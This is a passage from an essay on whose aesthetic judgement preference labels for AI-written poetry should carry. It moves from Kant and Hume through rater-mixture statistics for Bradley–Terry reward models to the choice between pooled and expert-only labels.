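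Kant also holds that no one can take a judgement of taste from someone else. He imagines a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful, whatever the public and his friends tell him, and who changes his mind of his own accord only later, when practice has sharpened his judgement. Kant also says he would stop his ears if a poet read him a poem he disliked and then cited famous critics and their rules in its defence. Hume hoped that a good enough argument could bring a bad critic to admit that the fault lay in himself, whereas for Kant an argument can prompt someone to reread the poem, but they must still judge it for themselves.

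On this view, a lay label can still be mistaken. A reader who is touched by a sentimental subject may call a poem beautiful when it is only agreeable, and a poet who is flattered to recognise an allusion may make the same mistake. Neither can always detect the mistake by introspection, and the stored label does not record the difference.

### Taking an expert's word

Kant's position led to a long debate about aesthetic testimony, which means relying on someone else's word about a work's merit. People depend on testimony for most of what they know, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), philosophers since Kant have doubted that people should rely on it in aesthetics. For example, someone who hasn't seen a film can normally say it is three hours long because a friend said so, but it would be odd for them to call it beautiful on the same basis.

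Some philosophers explain the oddness by denying that testimony can pass on aesthetic knowledge. Others think it can, but say people ought not to form their opinions that way. Their opponents reply that people routinely choose novels and films based on reviews, and that the only good reason for caution is that reliable critics are hard to identify.

Nguyen (2020), in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, starts from a tension. People want their aesthetic judgements to be correct, so they ought to defer to experts, yet they think they should judge for themselves. Nguyen compares aesthetic judgement to a game, in which players try to win but often play for the sake of playing. Readers likewise try to judge a poem correctly, but the value lies in interpreting and exploring it. A reader who copies an expert's verdict misses that activity, like someone who looks up the answer to a puzzle.

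*Autonomy and aesthetic valuing* objects that the account misconstrues the value of aesthetic belief and conflicts with the restrictions on testimony that it is supposed to explain. A reader who has no time to read a poem, and so has no engagement to lose, illustrates the second problem. If engagement were all that mattered, that reader could call the poem beautiful on a critic's word, but doing so would still sound odd.

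The implications for preference labels depend on who is relying on the expert. A lay rater who simply copies a poet's choice between poems has, on Kant's view, made no judgement of taste. The rater's label also adds no evidence beyond the poet's own choice. If a hundred raters copied one poet, they would agree perfectly, but the dataset would still contain only one person's judgement.

Nguyen's reason for not deferring applies to people who are trying to appreciate a poem. A developer who trains on the poet's label is trying to find out which poem is better, much as a puzzle's publisher needs the answer key, and deferring for that purpose is consistent with the game analogy. Philosophers who think that people can't gain aesthetic knowledge from testimony would object that the developer learns only that a poet preferred one poem. A user who later reads the chatbot's poem can still make up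 their own mind about it, though the training limits which poems they see.

### Disagreement without a mistake

Hume accepted that in some disagreements neither judgement is better. When two readers differ only in temperament, or in the customs of their time and country, he calls the difference "blameless on both sides". For example, a reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Hume applied this only to readers who had no defect of practice, delicacy or impartiality. Some recent philosophers drop that condition and extend the idea to matters of taste in general.

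Max Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. There is a short argument that this is impossible. Suppose the claim is "The rhymed poem is better." If it is true, the person who denies it believes something false, and if it is false, the person who asserts it does. Believing something false is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake.

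The simplest answer is that "better" means "better by my taste". Both people can then be right, but they no longer disagree, any more than two people do when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not." Kölbel, and John MacFarlane in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), hold instead that both people are talking about the same claim, which is true or false only relative to a standard of taste. A person is mistaken only if they believe something false by their own standard. On MacFarlane's version, whoever assesses a claim applies their own standard, even if someone else made the claim.

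The main difficulty is explaining how two people can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the rhymed poem is better by your standard, and a poet says that it is worse. You have to assess the poet's claim by your own standard, so you have to call it false, and the poet has to call your claim false for the same reason. Each of you therefore thinks the other is wrong. If you say instead that each of you is right by your own standard, neither of you is wrong, but you no longer seem to disagree about anything.

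MacFarlane accepts part of this. The two claims can't both be accurate by any one person's standard, and he thinks that is enough for a real disagreement. They are faultless only in the sense that each person has followed the rule of asserting what is true by their own standard. He suggests that people talk this way because calling each other wrong puts pressure on them to bring their tastes together. That is plausible for two friends choosing a restaurant, but less so for a reader in Manchester and a poet in Iowa who will never meet.

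Relativism also makes it hard to say what is wrong with preferring Ogilby to Milton. A relativist can say that the preference is rare, or that the judgement behind it is false by most people's standards. But if that judgement is true by the reader's own standards, the relativist can't point to any further mistake.

### What ordinary people think

Kant, and many philosophers since, took it for granted that people treat their judgements of beauty as valid for everyone. Cova, Olivola and colleagues tested this on more than 2,000 people in 19 countries in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum* (2019). When two people disagree about whether something is beautiful, participants could say that one is wrong, that both may be right, or that it makes no sense to speak of right and wrong. Most rejected the first answer. Cova and Pain, in earlier work that Andow discusses, had found much the same about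 beauty, although their participants readily said that someone must be wrong in disputes about matters of fact.

Pietroiusti's *Folk Aesthetic Intersubjectivism* discusses an objection from Contesi and colleagues (2024), who argue that philosophers were describing a belief implicit in what people do, which a questionnaire can't detect. For example, someone may tell a researcher that there is no disputing about taste and still argue about a film. The wording of the question also matters. A question about whether one thing is beautiful doesn't bring to mind a pair as unequal as Milton and Ogilby, and Hume would expect different answers to a question that did.

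A survey of whether people think aesthetic judgements can be correct is a clue to what lay raters mean when they label one poem "better". A rater who thinks nobody can be wrong about a poem has little reason to distinguish the better poem from the one they like more, while a poet who believes in standards may be answering a different question. The survey can't settle whether aesthetic judgements can be correct, because most people could be wrong about that.

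### One pair of goldfish poems

Suppose eight of ten poets choose the goldfish poem that jokes about the three-second memory, while 70 of 100 lay readers choose the one in couplets, in which an ocean grows in the fish's heart.

Hume would first check whether some readers had missed something in the poem. Some of the 70 readers may not have realised that each lap feels new because the fish has forgotten the last one, and the labels from any who missed this are worse for it. He would also check whether the poets are prejudiced against couplets, which are out of fashion. If some readers and poets still disagreed after both checks, he would probably attribute it to temperament.

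Levinson would ask whether the 70 would get more out of the poem with the joke if they read more poetry. If so, their labels accurately record what they enjoy now but are a poor guide to what they could enjoy. For Kant, neither the 70 nor the eight prove anything, and a reader who changes their choice after hearing what the poets chose has stopped judging. Nguyen would want that reader to go back to the poems, even at the risk of choosing wrongly again.

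A relativist would accept all 110 labels, except where someone misread a poem or clicked on the wrong one, but would object to pooling them. In the pooled labels, the poem with the joke would get 38 of 110 votes, or 35%, which describes neither the poets' standard nor the lay readers'.

These positions differ most over a reader who gets the joke, rereads both poems a week later and still prefers the couplets. A relativist sees no mistake, and Hume might call the preference innocent. Kant would say the reader and the poets can each keep demanding the other's agreement, though neither can compel it. Levinson's answer depends on how much poetry the reader has read, because someone with years of practice who still prefers the couplets has good evidence that the poets' favourite won't reward them more.

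## Can the divide be detected in preference data?

The relativist could object to pooling the 110 votes on the goldfish poems only because someone had recorded which votes came from poets. Preference datasets often don't record who gave each label. If both poets and lay readers labeled a dataset, the developer might still be able to tell from the labels that there were two groups, depending on what other data they kept.

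### Two populations behind one number

Suppose 90% of a developer's raters are lay readers, who each choose poem A over poem B with probability 0.70. The other 10% are experts, who choose A with probability 0.15. The share of labels for A is then

$$0.9 \times 0.70 + 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.645$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, a share of 0.645 means that A scores about 0.60 higher than B. Lay labels alone would give a gap of 0.85, and expert labels alone a gap of −1.73. The pooled scores therefore rank the poems in the opposite order from the experts and don't show that the two groups disagreed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to mixed labels ranks outputs by their average share of wins, a voting rule called the Borda count, so a tenth of the raters get about a tenth of the votes, however strongly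 they feel.

Now imagine a population with no experts, in which everyone chooses A with probability 0.645. If the raters are anonymous, its labels for this pair look exactly like those of the mixed population. Showing the pair to more people doesn't help. A stranger drawn from either population has a 0.645 chance of choosing A, so the number of votes for A among ten strangers follows the same distribution in both. All ten choose A about 1.2% of the time, for example, whether or not some of them are poets. (This assumes that raters are assigned at random. If a vendor sent some batches to a team of poets, those batches would look different.)

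A share of 0.645 for A could also come from a population in which most people have no preference. Up to 71% of raters could be tossing a coin, provided that the other 29% always choose A. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference, not how much of the disagreement is lasting or how many raters had no preference and picked an answer because the interface required one. A "can't choose" button would show how many raters are undecided, but not whether the rest fall into groups.

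### Can more poems make up for missing identities?

In principle, the divide can be detected. If every rater has the same scores, the gap between the first and third of any three poems equals the sum of the two gaps in between. Suppose A beats B, and B beats a third poem, C, each 64.5% of the time. A uniform population should then choose A over C 76.8% of the time. In the mixed population, if the two groups disagree about B and C as they do about A and B, the figure is 76.3%, and this small shortfall is a sign of the divide.

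Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that such traces are enough to recover two Bradley–Terry groups from anonymous data on five or more items, except in special cases of measure zero. Counting the unknowns makes five plausible. Four poems give six pairs but seven unknowns: three score gaps for each group and the size of one group. Five poems give ten pairs and nine unknowns.

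The theorem assumes unlimited data, though, and a shortfall of half a percentage point is hard to detect in a finite sample. A developer would need about 80,000 labels comparing A and C alone to detect it reliably, even if the other two shares were known exactly. Each group would also have to follow the Bradley–Terry formula almost perfectly, since any small departure from it could look like a hidden group.

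*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) describes one of the exceptions. If half of the raters have exactly opposite tastes to the other half, every pair splits evenly, however strong those tastes are. The paper shows that asking each rater to pick the best of three outputs instead of two solves the problem in theory, given a simple scoring model, unlimited raters and enough variety in the outputs. That would be an easy change to an interface, but it can't be applied to existing labels.

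### What rater identities add

An anonymous ID for each rater is much more useful, because it shows which labels came from the same person. Suppose each rater also judges a second pair, with one poem like A and one like B, and each group has the same probabilities as before. The table compares the mixed and uniform populations with a third population that has no experts, where 27.5% of raters click at random. All three produce the same pooled share, 0.645.

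| Population | A-type both times | One of each | B-type both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% lay, 10% expert | 0.443 | 0.404 | 0.153 |
| Everyone alike | 0.416 | 0.458 | 0.126 |
| 72.5% lay, 27.5% clicking at random | 0.424 | 0.442 | 0.134 |

Raters in the mixed population repeat their choices more often, because a rater who chose the B-type poem once is more likely to be an expert and so more likely to choose it again. The difference between 0.443 and 0.416 is small, so a developer with two labels per rater would need about 550 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Collecting more labels from the same raters helps a great deal. If each rater judged 20 such pairs, lay raters would choose the A-type poem 14 times on average and experts three times. A cutoff between eight and nine A-type choices would misclassify fewer than 1% of either group.

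The developer could instead show raters the same pair twice. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between how often two raters disagree and how often one rater contradicts their earlier choice depends only on lasting differences between raters. In the mixed population, two raters disagree 45.8% of the time and one rater contradicts their earlier choice 40.4% of the time. If everyone were alike, both figures would be 45.8%. The proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent, so the showings need to be weeks apart.

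Two labels per rater can show that raters differ, but not that they form two groups, because a population whose tastes vary smoothly could also produce the 0.443. Three labels per rater begin to distinguish the two cases. The chance of three A-type choices in a row is 0.309 with the two groups and about 0.319 with one such smooth distribution, so telling them apart takes far more raters or more labels from each rater.

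Public datasets often lack repeat ratings of the same output by the same person. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) chose the two datasets they studied in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* partly because the more widely used ones rarely include such ratings.

### Finding a group doesn't name it

A method that works perfectly on the example would show that 10% of raters choose A-type poems 15% of the time and that the other 90% choose them 70% of the time. It wouldn't show that the 10% are poets, since they could also be people who misread the instructions and clicked the worse poem, or lay readers who dislike rhyme. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes a formal version of this limit. Even when the data determine the groups, they do so only up to "label switching", which means that swapping the groups' names doesn't change the fit.

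A developer can identify the expert and lay groups in two ways. One is to ask raters about their background, such as whether they have published or edited poetry. The other is to use an anchor set, a collection of pairs that raters of known expertise have already judged. If poets choose the A-type poem 15% of the time on the anchor set and students choose it 70% of the time, the developer can compare any other rater's choices with both. A match with the poets shows only that the rater judges as they do, since a lay reader may share their taste. This matters if the developer is paying for trained raters, but may not if it only wants the labels poets would give.

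### Six methods and what they need

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have several ways to model differences between raters. Most of them need rater identities.

| Method | Rater identities? | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability model | Yes | Several raters per item, many items per rater, and items that have a true answer |
| Judge response model | Yes | Several judges' scores for the same works |
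| Judge-aware ranking | Yes | Each judge's comparisons among a shared set of outputs |
| Distributional preference learning | No | Many comparisons of similar outputs |
| Mixture of Bradley–Terry models | No | Many comparisons, and a choice of how many groups to look for |
| Latent variable per rater | Yes | Several labels from each rater |

The oldest method is a reliability model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It first estimates the true answer to each item, for instance by majority vote, and uses those answers to estimate how often each rater is right. It then gives the more accurate raters more weight, updates the answers, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. This works well for questions such as whether a patient has a disease, as long as most raters are better than chance.

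The model would do badly on the poems. The majority prefers the A-type poem, so the model would treat A as correct and estimate that lay readers are 70% accurate and poets 15% accurate. Because it estimates that poets are wrong 85% of the time, it would count a poet's vote for B as evidence for A, with about twice the weight of a lay reader's vote for A. More data on the poets would strengthen this effect.

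Judge response models come from the psychology of creativity. Myszkowski and Storme, in *Judge response theory?*, proposed them for the Consensual Assessment Technique, to treat differences between judges as a psychological process instead of random error. Such a model can estimate how lenient each judge is and how well they distinguish good work from bad, though only the second estimate matters for preference labels. The simplest version assumes that each work has a single underlying level of quality, so poets who consistently rank poems the other way from a student majority would seem to be poor judges of that quality.

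*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) does something similar for comparisons. It adds a number for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model, which measures how sharply the judge's choices follow the shared ranking, and gives less weight to judges with low numbers. The framework was meant for ranking language models, but the paper suggests using it for expert panels too. The paper acknowledges that each judge gets a single number for all subjects, so the number can't show that someone is reliable on poetry but unreliable on code.

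Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, add a term for disagreement. The log-odds that judge $k$ prefers output $i$ to output $j$ are

$$\gamma_k(\mu_i-\mu_j) + U_k \cdot (V_i - V_j)$$

Here $\mu$ is the panel's shared score for an output, and $\gamma_k$ is how strongly judge $k$ follows it. $V$ describes features of the outputs on which judges differ, and $U_k$ is how much judge $k$ likes or dislikes those features. In the paper's example, a coding expert and two general judges compare a correct but terse answer with a polished one that has a fatal bug. The expert prefers the correct answer and the other two prefer the polished one. The correct answer gets about 31% of the pooled votes, and collecting more votes makes the wrong conclusion more certain. The extra term preserves the expert's preference, but the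 shared score is an average over the panel, so it still favours the more numerous kind of judge.

Distributional preference learning, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, works without rater identities. Its reward model gives each output a range of scores instead of one, usually with a mean and a variance. If the ranges for two outputs overlap heavily, the model predicts a nearly even split between them. A wide range means that something missing from the model's input, such as who the rater was, affects the judgement. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When the model was trained on only one kind of label, the text explained 89% or 77% of the estimated variation in scores, depending on the kind. When it was trained on both without being told which was which, that fell to 53%.

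The method detected the mixture there, but it can't do so from a single pair. A share of 0.645 fits either a small gap with narrow ranges or a gap twice as large with ranges twice as wide, so the model has to estimate the width from comparisons with other outputs and an assumption about the shape of the ranges. It also measures only how much the scores vary, so a poem that splits poets from lay readers could get the same wide range as one that confuses everybody.

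Researchers can use mixture models to look for the groups. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) fits several Bradley–Terry models at once, each for a hidden group, and weights the groups according to the prompt. It also proves that when groups differ, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no amount of data can remove. In the poem example, the average training penalty is 0.650 for the pooled model and 0.592 for one that is given each rater's group.

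*MiCRo* needs only chosen and rejected outputs, so it suits existing datasets. But its users set the number of groups by hand, and two of its three training sets mixed judgements made on different rating criteria. Results from those two sets are evidence that it can separate criteria, but not evidence that it can separate kinds of people. A poetry dataset might well yield one group that rewards clarity and another that rewards originality, with poets and lay readers in both.

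If a developer knows which rater gave each label, they can group the raters rather than the individual labels. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) counts how often each item wins and loses in each rater's comparisons, then groups raters with similar counts. The method by Chidambaram and colleagues estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each group, trains a language model for each group on labels weighted by those probabilities, and then updates the probabilities. In the poem example, a rater has a 10% chance of being an expert before any of their choices are known, 47% after two B-type choices, and 88% after four.

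Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use a network to summarise a rater's taste as a position in an abstract space, based on a few of that person's labels. They make the reward model's scores depend on this position, without sorting raters into a fixed number of groups. They report that the positions of users with different preferences separate clearly. If poets and lay readers are two distinct groups, their positions should form two clusters, while a gradual difference should produce one elongated cluster.

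Most of this evidence comes from simulated raters or from disagreements that the researchers built in. Members of a simulated group tend to share the same preferences, but real poets often disagree with each other, as the SciFaiku poets did.

### How reward models treat contested pairs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had been public only in combined form, and used them to study real disagreement. MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Leaving out cases where raters had only slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

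The researchers then sorted samples of the contested pairs by cause. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
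| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Claims about what the model can do | 4% | 4% |

One of the table's examples under aesthetic taste is a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and a poet and a casual reader might well judge the responses differently. Complexity could also divide experts from lay raters, since a simple explanation of a physics problem may help a lay rater but bore an expert. But the researchers didn't compare raters by training, and they inferred the causes of disagreement from the text, so the table can't show how much of the disagreement was between experts and lay raters.

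They also tested whether reward models' predictions reflect disagreement among raters. They trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref, once with the majority label for each pair and once with every rater's label, and recorded each model's confidence in the response it scored higher in new pairs.

| Kind of pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 |
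| Raters agreed on a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Raters disagreed | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Raters disagreed strongly | 0.820 | 0.690 |

The models were about as confident on contested pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, and slightly more confident when the disagreement was strong. Using all the labels lowered confidence on every kind of pair, but barely helped distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, confidence was only slightly lower when raters disagreed (0.722) than when they agreed (0.751).

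Majority labels inflate confidence for the same reason that majority verdicts exaggerated the experts' preference in the smaller fiction study. In the poem example, keeping only the majority choice of five random raters raises the share for A from 0.645 to 0.757 and nearly doubles the score gap, to 1.14. This unintentionally hides more of the experts' opposition.

The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because four raters can agree by chance. Four people drawn from the mixed population would all choose the same poem about 19% of the time, so the wider population would probably disagree about some of the pairs counted as "agreed". That would reduce the difference between the rows, but it doesn't explain why strong disagreement came with the highest confidence.

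When the researchers trained a model to predict a range of scores from all the labels, it got better at picking out contested pairs, by 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This suggests that text carries some information about which outputs will divide people, but it doesn't show whether text also carries information about which people will disagree.

### Two clusters of readers

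One study seems to find the expert–lay divide by grouping readers by their preferences, without using their expertise. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, readability, variety of themes and changes in sentiment. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories that reader would rate higher, and recorded how much the model relied on each feature. They then used these measurements to sort the readers into two clusters.

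Although the sorting didn't use the readers' backgrounds, one cluster consisted mainly of lay readers and the other mainly of critics and professional writers. Models for the mainly lay cluster relied more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, while models for the other cluster relied more on themes, rhetorical variety and sentiment.

It may have used something nearly as good, though, because lay readers and experts had rated different stories.

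| Dataset | Texts | Readers | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLM | 122 very short film synopses | 68 business students | 7 points |
| HANNA | 1,056 stories | 10 crowd workers | 5 points |
| Confederacy | 65 comic stories from one prompt | 10 writing students | 10 points |
| TTCW | 48 stories, 12 from *The New Yorker* | 7 critics and writers | 14 yes-or-no questions |
| Pron vs Prompt | 180 longer film synopses | 6 critics | 7 points |

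No text had ratings from both a lay reader and an expert, so a method that could only tell the datasets apart would also seem to tell experts from lay readers.

Differences between the texts could produce this result even if all readers had the same taste. A feature can't help predict a reader's choices if the texts hardly differ in it. The synopses that the business students read were about 80 words long and contained, on average, at most one or two kinds of rhetorical device, so the students had little rhetoric to respond to. The stories and synopses that experts read contained eight to eleven kinds. In *Pron vs Prompt*, the novelist Patricio Pron's synopses varied in sentiment far more than GPT-4's did, so anyone who preferred his writing, for whatever reason, would seem to care about sentiment.

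The weights also show only how much a reader's choices depend on a feature, not whether the reader likes it. If the method measured rhyme in the poem example, lay readers who love rhyme and poets who avoid it could end up in the same cluster.

Some evidence suggests that the clusters reflect more than quirks of single datasets. The two lay datasets differ from each other in length, scale and type of reader, and so do the two expert datasets, yet each pair mostly clustered together. But there are only seven ways to divide four datasets into two clusters, and one of them matches expertise, so the match could easily be luck. Both expert datasets also compare professional writers with strong language models, which could also explain why they clustered together.

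The data from the ten writing students come closest to a fair test, because the students had similar training, read stories from the same prompt and used the same scale. They were spread across both clusters. Marco and colleagues interpret this as a sign of intermediate taste, but it could also be noise, since each student rated only 13 stories.

I think the two clusters are a good hypothesis, but this data can't confirm it. The obvious check is to have the critics rate the business students' synopses and the business students rate the *New Yorker* stories. In the fiction experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts and lay readers judged the same excerpts, so the gap between those groups can't come from different texts. Anyone with the individual labels from that experiment could hide the raters' backgrounds and see whether a clustering method recovers them.

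### Raters who contradict themselves

All of these methods assume that raters have preferences, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't reflect one. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that small changes in wording can change their answers. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's polite greeting, on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

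In 20% of the pairs checked in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests, one person had given scores at least 15 points apart to very similar material. The PluriHarms figure overstates inconsistency because it includes pairs of requests that differed in harmfulness. Among pairs of requests that meant the same thing, the figure was about 29%.

The researchers also classified 44 of the PRISM cases in which a person had scored the same exchange differently. They judged that 25 reflected no real opinion, 14 an opinion formed on the spot, four a misreading or similar failure, and one a real but unsettled view. These counts cover only inconsistent answers and depend on the researchers' own reading of each case.

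In PluriHarms, less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings, and removing the least consistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. PluriHarms reports in its summary that filtering shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but that figure is the difference between the more and less consistent halves. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by roughly half as much. The link between consistency and higher ratings could partly come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

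Inattention is a serious rival explanation for the poem data. If 27.5% of raters click at random, the pooled share is 0.645 even with no experts, and raters repeat their own choices slightly more often than a uniform population would. A clustering method might then report two groups, one of which consists only of inattentive raters.

Repeating pairs can help distinguish experts who disagree with the majority from raters who click at random. Random clickers give the same answer twice 50% of the time and choose the majority's preferred response about half the time. The experts in the example give the same answer twice 74.5% of the time, compared with 58% for lay raters, and choose the majority's preferred response far less than half the time.

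Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a limit of consistency checks. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every check while answering a different question from someone who takes it to mean "supportive". Similarly, a poet who judges craft and a reader who judges enjoyment could both be perfectly consistent. To detect these differences in interpretation, the developer has to vary the question or ask raters what they thought it meant.

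### A study that would settle it for one dataset

Suppose a developer has a large set of poem comparisons, with an anonymous ID for each rater, and wants to know whether the raters include both experts and lay readers. The developer would recruit 100 people with no training in poetry, 100 who have published or edited it, and 200 of the dataset's existing raters. The experts should come from several traditions, such as university workshops, performance poetry and small magazines.

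Everyone judges the same 40 pairs of poems from the dataset. The order of the poems is randomised, and there is a "can't choose" option. A few weeks later they judge ten of those pairs again, with the sides swapped. Half of each group, chosen at random, answers "Which poem do you enjoy more?" and the other half "Which poem is better written?" The existing raters fill in a background questionnaire at the end, so that it can't influence their judgements.

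Forty pairs should be enough even if real groups overlap more than those in the example. The groups might differ only as much as experts and lay raters did over prompted AI fiction (27% against 57%). If everyone in a group had that group's probability, the best cutoff would misclassify about 22% of lay raters and 10% of experts after ten labels each, but only about 2% of each group after 40. Among 200 existing raters, 20 of them experts, about four lay raters would then be mistaken for experts. At two minutes a pair and $150 an hour, the top rate Mint reported for poets, the 100 experts would cost about $25,000.

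An analyst who doesn't know anyone's background then looks for groups in the labels, choosing the number of groups by how well each version predicts labels that the analyst set aside. Only afterwards does the developer reveal who the experts are. The developer should write down in advance how to read each result:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other | Noise, with no lasting differences between raters |
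| One group is inconsistent and close to an even split | Carelessness or no real preference |
| Consistent groups that don't match training | Differences in taste unrelated to expertise |
| Groups match training under one question but not the other | Mostly a difference in what raters take "better" to mean |
| Groups match training under both questions | A real divide between experts and lay readers |

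If the last result holds, the 40 pairs can serve as an anchor set. The developer can compare each of the 200 existing raters with the known experts and lay readers, check the result against the questionnaires, and estimate how much of the dataset came from each kind of rater. If the existing raters all resemble the lay group, no method could have detected the divide in this dataset, because the divide is real but absent from the data.

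## Whose judgement should the labels carry, and how can a reward model carry it?

Suppose the study finds a real divide, with poets choosing the A-type poem 15% of the time and lay readers 70%. The developer still has to decide what to do with the labels. It could pool them, keep only the experts' labels, give some raters more weight, train a separate score for each audience, or ask raters for more than a choice between two texts. This choice determines whose taste the language model will write for, so the arguments about it are partly ethical.

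### Pooling everyone's labels

If the developer does nothing, every label counts once and poem A scores about 0.60 higher than poem B. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of averaging as utilitarian with equal weights. It is crude utilitarianism, because a label records which poem a reader preferred but not how much more the reader would gain from it.

The main argument for pooling is that it respects the people who will read the poems. If nine users in ten are lay readers, poem A will please more users, and a developer who overrules their preference should give them a reason. Jeremy Bentham held that a children's game is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. On that view, the poets should have ten votes in a hundred, and their training is no reason to give them more.

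But this is an argument for using labels from the people who will read the output, and raters are often different people. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from votes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. Voters there can be writers or casual readers, and the votes don't show which. Because older stories have longer to collect votes, *LitBench* used only pairs in which the newer story had clearly more votes. Its best reward models picked the story with more votes in 78% of test pairs, compared with 73% for the best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

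Fein and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 prompts, and asked 46 crowd workers to compare the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. The workers chose the highest-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. Some of the drop may come from the change to AI-written stories, but a reward model that predicts one group's votes well evidently can't be relied on to predict what other people will choose. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) nevertheless uses a model trained on votes for Reddit stories as its gold standard, so a better result in that paper means closer agreement with a model of Reddit's voters.

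A developer can also keep pooling but make the reward model less confident about contested pairs. Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3 70B, answer each comparison ten times, as a stand-in for ten people. They converted the split into a margin between 0 and 1, and trained the reward model to score the chosen output higher by an extra amount equal to that margin. A unanimous pair has a margin of 1, while a split like the one over poems A and B gives about 0.29.

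Padmakumar and colleagues tested this on 150 pairs, for which three people had estimated how a group of ten would split. For questions with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. For questions with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The gain is small, and it depends on a language model's guesses about how much people disagree. The method also leaves poem A ahead. They acknowledge that a majority vote of this kind can become a "tyranny of the majority".

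The danger is greater in training than in an election, because the language model writes for everyone. If it learns to produce whichever poem scores higher, small differences in popularity can remove whole kinds of writing, and the 35.5% of readers who would have chosen B get A-type poems too.

Language models seem to write more narrowly after training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed two families of small open models through training on example answers and then on preferences. When measured with a model from the other family, the trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per word or word fragment in one family and about 24% less surprising in the other. Marco and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which alignment with human preferences lowered a measure of originality, based on how much of a text someone could reconstruct from snippets on the web, by about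 30%.

Neither result shows that lay taste is to blame. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, the first stage of training, on example answers, had already made the stories more predictable. When the same models acted as judges, training hardly changed how often they preferred the more predictable story. Expert labels could narrow a model's writing too, if the experts all had similar training.

### Keeping only the experts' labels

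If the developer discards the lay labels, poem B scores 1.73 higher than poem A. Researchers already use experts alone to test reward models for fiction. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), for example, tests a storytelling reward model against 500 pairs of stories judged by professional screenwriters.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) presents a broader test, WritingPreferenceBench, with 1,800 pairs of texts, some in English and some in Chinese. The researchers removed texts with serious errors so that raters would choose based on creativity, style and emotional effect. An annotation service supplied 11 raters with experience of evaluating creative writing. To qualify, they had to critique sample texts in line with the researchers' rubric. They then trained for eight hours, partly on examples with agreed answers. These requirements are a weaker criterion for expertise than publication, and they also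 select for people who accept the rubric.

Four standard reward models, which give each text a single score, agreed with these labels only 52.7% of the time on average. Three reward models that reason in words before they choose averaged about 65% across both languages. The paper compares the 52.7% with 81.8%, but the higher figure is the best reasoning model's result in English. The English results for two of the four standard models are also identical in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Even so, a developer can't assume that an ordinary reward model has already learned literary judgement. Reasoning in words doesn't reliably help either, since it lowered accuracy from 78% to 72% in Fein and colleagues' experiment.

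In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for deferring to experienced judges. He held that if all or almost all people who know two pleasures clearly prefer one, that pleasure is the more desirable. If these judges disagree, the majority decides, and people who know only one of the pleasures have no say. Mill's test therefore seems to favour poets over lay readers, because most poets have read plenty of both simple rhymes and difficult verse, while many lay readers know only the rhymes.

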